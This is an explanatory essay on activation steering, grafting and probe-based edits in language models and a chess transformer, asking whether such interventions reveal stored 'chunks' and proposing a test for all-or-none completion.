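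In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues tried to help a network reuse what it had learned. They trained two identical networks on the words ABCD, GHI and JKLMN, scattered among Es, and then trained both on a new word, ABCDLMN. Both had learned to expect E after ABCD. In one network, whenever D arrived, the researchers grafted in the state it normally has when it reads K after J, which made the network predict L. This network learned the new word faster than the other.

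The graft supplied the step from D to L, the only one in the new word that neither network had seen. That would help a network whether or not it stored words as units. The experiment also reused LMN, a fragment of a word, though a learner that stores chunks should find whole words easier to reuse. Wu and colleagues could compare ABCDLMN with ABCDGHI, which joins two complete words, and check whether any advantage remains once they stop grafting.

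### "Cheese" and "cake" in LLaMA-3

For LLaMA-3-8B, Wu and colleagues grafted only the neurons whose values stay close to their average whenever a word occurs. They set these neurons to their average values at one position in a prompt and let the model write. Their conference slides show replies to "Hello, how are you doing?":

| Graft | What LLaMA-3 wrote |
|---|---|
| None | A self-description by a young law student who loves art |
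| "Cake" | Thoughts about the word "cake" and whether all cakes are sweet |
| "Cheese" | Remarks on the best part of the cheese and its uses |

They also did the reverse, which they call *freezing*. When they set a word's neurons to zero, the model could avoid using the word even when given prompts designed to elicit it. The slides report a larger grafting test (N = 100) and conclude that grafting nudges LLaMA towards the target for many concepts and types of query. In a summary of the project, the researchers argue that such interventions show neural chunks influence the computation and don't merely correlate with it.

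That conclusion is reasonable, but the comparisons are too limited to support a stronger one. The examples compare altered text with unaltered text, which shows only that the intervention had some effect. The main text of the February paper doesn't describe a control using the same number of randomly chosen neurons, or any measure of whether the model still writes fluently or answers the question. In the slides, neither grafted reply returns the greeting, but the unaltered reply doesn't either, so we can't tell from this example how much damage the graft did.

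Grafting may also do little more than insert a word. If the method keeps most of the neurons, the new activation closely resembles the one LLaMA produces when it processes "cheese". In an early layer, this is nearly the same as typing "cheese" into the prompt, so it isn't surprising that the model then writes about cheese.

Freezing has a different problem, because it sets the kept neurons to zero, which is not a neutral value. Some of these neurons may have nearly the same large value for every word, so zeroing them could disturb the model's writing in general. The researchers could check for this by freezing "cake" and counting how often the model still writes "cheese".

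### Why a topic's average steers a model anyway

Even with good controls, successful steering would be weak evidence for chunks. Suppose a network has perpendicular directions for "cheese" and "cake", and the logit of each word is the amount of its direction in the activation. In text about cheesecake, the average activation contains one extra unit of each:

average for cheesecake − average for other text = (1, 1)

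Adding s times this difference raises both logits by s. The model writes more about cheesecake, although this network has no unit for it.

The same should work for a topic like weddings in Norway, which hardly anyone would call a chunk. A researcher could average the activations on texts about Norwegian weddings, subtract the average for other texts, and get a *difference-of-means* direction that makes the model mention both weddings and Norway. To learn about chunks from such directions, researchers would have to show that "cheesecake" steers better than an arbitrary pair such as "cheese" and "volcano" when the individual words in both pairs are equally easy to steer.

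*Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (2026) cites work by Karvonen, who used a contrast between activations to change the skill level of a chess-playing language model, which then won more games. Skill is a property of a whole way of playing rather than a configuration of pieces, but the model still has a direction for it that can be used to steer how well it plays.

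Researchers can also steer with neurons picked only for their effect. The post *Do we need sparsity afterall* ranked 239,616 neurons by a score that combines the change in each neuron's activation with its estimated influence on the output. Steering the top 100 shifted the output by 11.06 logits and flipped the model's prediction, while steering random neurons shifted it by 0.05. A large effect is expected because the 100 neurons were selected for their influence on that prediction, and they need not work together on anything else.

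Benchmarks give little reason to think that internal units are the best way to control a model. AxBench, which Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues published in 2025, compared methods for making Gemma models write about a chosen concept. Prompting worked best, and sparse autoencoder features were not competitive. On the separate task of detecting concepts, difference-of-means directions were among the best methods.

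A prompted model computes its own activations at every layer and position, whereas steering usually changes only some of them. This difference should matter less if networks complete partial patterns. But models also have a lot of training in following written instructions, which could explain why prompting works better than steering, whether or not networks complete partial patterns.

### Removing a piece from a chess model's board

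Chess makes it easier to tell whether an edit has worked, because the rules determine which moves are legal on the edited board. *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* trained a 12-layer transformer on the moves of online games. The model was not given board positions, but linear probes could recover from its activations which piece stood on each square.

The researchers then used the probes to edit the board. They found the piece the model was most likely to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on that square:

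edited activation = x − γw

Here w is the probe's direction, and γ scales the change to half the length of the normalised activation. If the edit works, the model should behave as if the piece were gone and choose moves that are legal without it. The score is the total probability the model gives to such moves.

| Edit | Probability of moves that are legal without the piece |
|---|---|
| None | 41.0% |
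| Directions from sparse autoencoders | About 41% |
| Linear probe | 88.8% |

The study reports success rates of 88% for linear probes and 41% for sparse autoencoders. An unedited model also scores 41%, because much of its probability is already on moves by other pieces, so the autoencoder edits achieved almost nothing. On the original board, the model gives 99.7% of its probability to legal moves. The linear edits therefore closed about (88.8 − 41.0)/(99.7 − 41.0), or 81%, of the gap between the unedited model's score and that level.

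A random change of the same length left the model's first choice unchanged 98.75% of the time, compared with 0.05% for the linear edit. When the researchers instead patched in the model's own activation from six tokens later in the game, the model gave only 62% of its probability to moves legal in the later position and 55% to moves legal in the original one. Patching in a whole natural activation therefore worked worse than an edit aimed at one piece, perhaps because the activation conflicted with the earlier moves that the model could still attend to.

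The comparison with sparse autoencoders is fairer than the one by Wu and colleagues, because both methods could use labels for the pieces. One set of autoencoder directions came from a probe trained on the feature strengths, and the other from the difference between the average strengths when a piece was present and when it was absent. The researchers suspect that the autoencoder's dictionary combines unrelated aspects of the board whenever this improves reconstruction, producing features much like the combined ones in the toy networks. They tested only one type of autoencoder on one model, so a different dictionary might work better.

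The most relevant result for chunking may be an edit of four squares at once. After 1. e4 d5, the model gave 75.8% of its probability to capturing the black pawn on d5. The researchers subtracted the directions for black pawns on d5 and e7 and added those for black pawns on d7 and e5, as if Black had played e5 instead. The model then gave 76% to moving White's d-pawn and almost none to moving the e-pawn, which was now blocked. The researchers changed a pawn structure, the kind of configuration that often made up a chess master's chunks, using only directions for single pieces and without finding a unit for the whole structure.

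The edits worked for most squares and types of piece, so there is no obvious sign that the model restores a missing piece to complete a familiar configuration. However, the study didn't compare pieces inside common configurations with isolated ones. The clearest failures were black queens on White's back row, especially on a1. The researchers suggest that these failures are related to pawn promotion, which is rare and which the model also has trouble predicting.

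### Why a readable unit may not be a good control

In the chess study, probes decoded the board most accurately from layers 7 and 8, but edits worked best in layers 3 to 7. Before layer 3, the model apparently doesn't represent enough of the board for an edit to change much. By the late layers, it has probably already used the board to choose a move, so an edit comes too late. Someone who picks the layer with the most accurate probe could therefore easily pick one where steering is already getting worse.

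An internal score can also be misleading, because a large drop in it may not make the opposite behaviour likely. *Function vectors as a model diffing tool*, an exploratory post about models trained to give bad medical advice, added a direction associated with that training to a clean model. The margin between safe and unsafe answers fell from +25.1 logits to −0.2, but 9 of 15 generated answers were still safe. The score and the behaviour may not conflict as much as the post suggests, because a margin near zero should mean roughly even odds. If −0.2 were the log odds of a safe answer, we would expect about seven safe answers out of 15, and nine is well within chance variation.

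Steering is also harder when a whole shares directions with its parts. In the chess model, the direction for a black queen was close to the sum of the directions for "black" and "queen" on the same square, so subtracting it also subtracts both components. Colour and type are attributes rather than parts of a chunk, but the same arithmetic would apply to a phrase. If a language model represents "New York Times" as a sum that includes "New York", steering it away from the newspaper will also steer it away from the city.

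Chunking research gives no assurance that researchers can change one unit without affecting others. If units nest, changing the smaller ones should disturb the larger ones. A researcher can change a larger unit separately only if it also has a component of its own, like the interaction term for "walk" as a verb. Even then, the researcher has to find that component and remove what it shares with the smaller units.

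Language models also spread information over several positions. Llama-2-7b represents "northeastern" as a word at its last token but keeps all four token positions, so other attention heads can still copy the individual tokens. Editing the representation at the last token may therefore change how the model uses the word's meaning while leaving its spelling available.

Facts can also have more than one location. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber et al., 2025) studied facts that models learned through additional training, such as who appeared in a new film. The models could retrieve such a fact both at the name of the person or thing and just before the answer, so an edit at the name could miss the second location.

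Patching has trouble separating the two routes because it also replaces everything else the activation contains. *Localizing finetuned information in transformers*, a post on the same method, explains that patching the final position in an early layer can remove information that determines what attention fetches from earlier tokens. Patching it in a late layer can remove what attention has already fetched. Nief and colleagues instead keep the activations and exchange some of the *weights*, the learned numbers the network computes with, between the original model and the retrained one. This changes what a component does without overwriting its input. Exchanging weights could also help test units that span several tokens, if researchers had two versions of a model and only one had learned the phrase.

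### A test of all-or-none completion

To test for completion, researchers could choose a familiar phrase and find the activation it normally produces. They would set some of the numbers in an ordinary activation to the phrase's values, starting with 10% of them and working up to 90%, and leave the others alone. In a later layer, they would measure how far the numbers they had not touched moved towards the phrase:

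completion = (after − before) · (phrase − before) / |phrase − before|²

Each term lists the activations in that layer that the push does not directly change, measured without the push, with it, or when the model reads the phrase normally. The completion score is 0 if these activations don't move towards their values for the phrase and 1 if they reach them. In an additive network, the score should rise steadily as the push gets stronger. If the network completes the phrase, the score should stay near 0 and then jump to near 1.

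Measuring the output instead could show a jump where the network has none. Suppose the logit of "cheese" starts at −6 and rises by 1 with each step of steering strength. At strengths of 3, 6 and 9, the probability of "cheese" is about 5%, 50% and 95%. This jump comes entirely from converting logits to probabilities. The chess researchers found that edits weaker than their chosen strength had little or no effect, while edits more than ten times as strong produced nonsense. We can't tell from these results whether the activations crossed a threshold.

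Averaging can hide a real jump. If one prompt needs a push of 30% and another needs 60%, the average over many prompts will rise smoothly even though every run is all-or-none. The researchers would have to check whether the scores from individual runs cluster near 0 and 1. They would also have to measure completion before the model writes anything, because once it has written "cheese", that word becomes part of its input.

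Even a clear jump might come from general properties of the network, such as its ReLUs, so the comparison should include two controls: loose sequences with the same statistics as the phrases, and the phrases' own words in an unfamiliar order. If the network chunks familiar phrases, they should complete from a smaller push than either control.

Someone may already have run a version of this experiment. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* is a related attempt to replicate Jack Lindsey's work on whether Claude models detect concepts injected into their activations. But that work concerns what a model reports about its own state. A test of completion would inject only part of a concept and look for the missing part in the activations.
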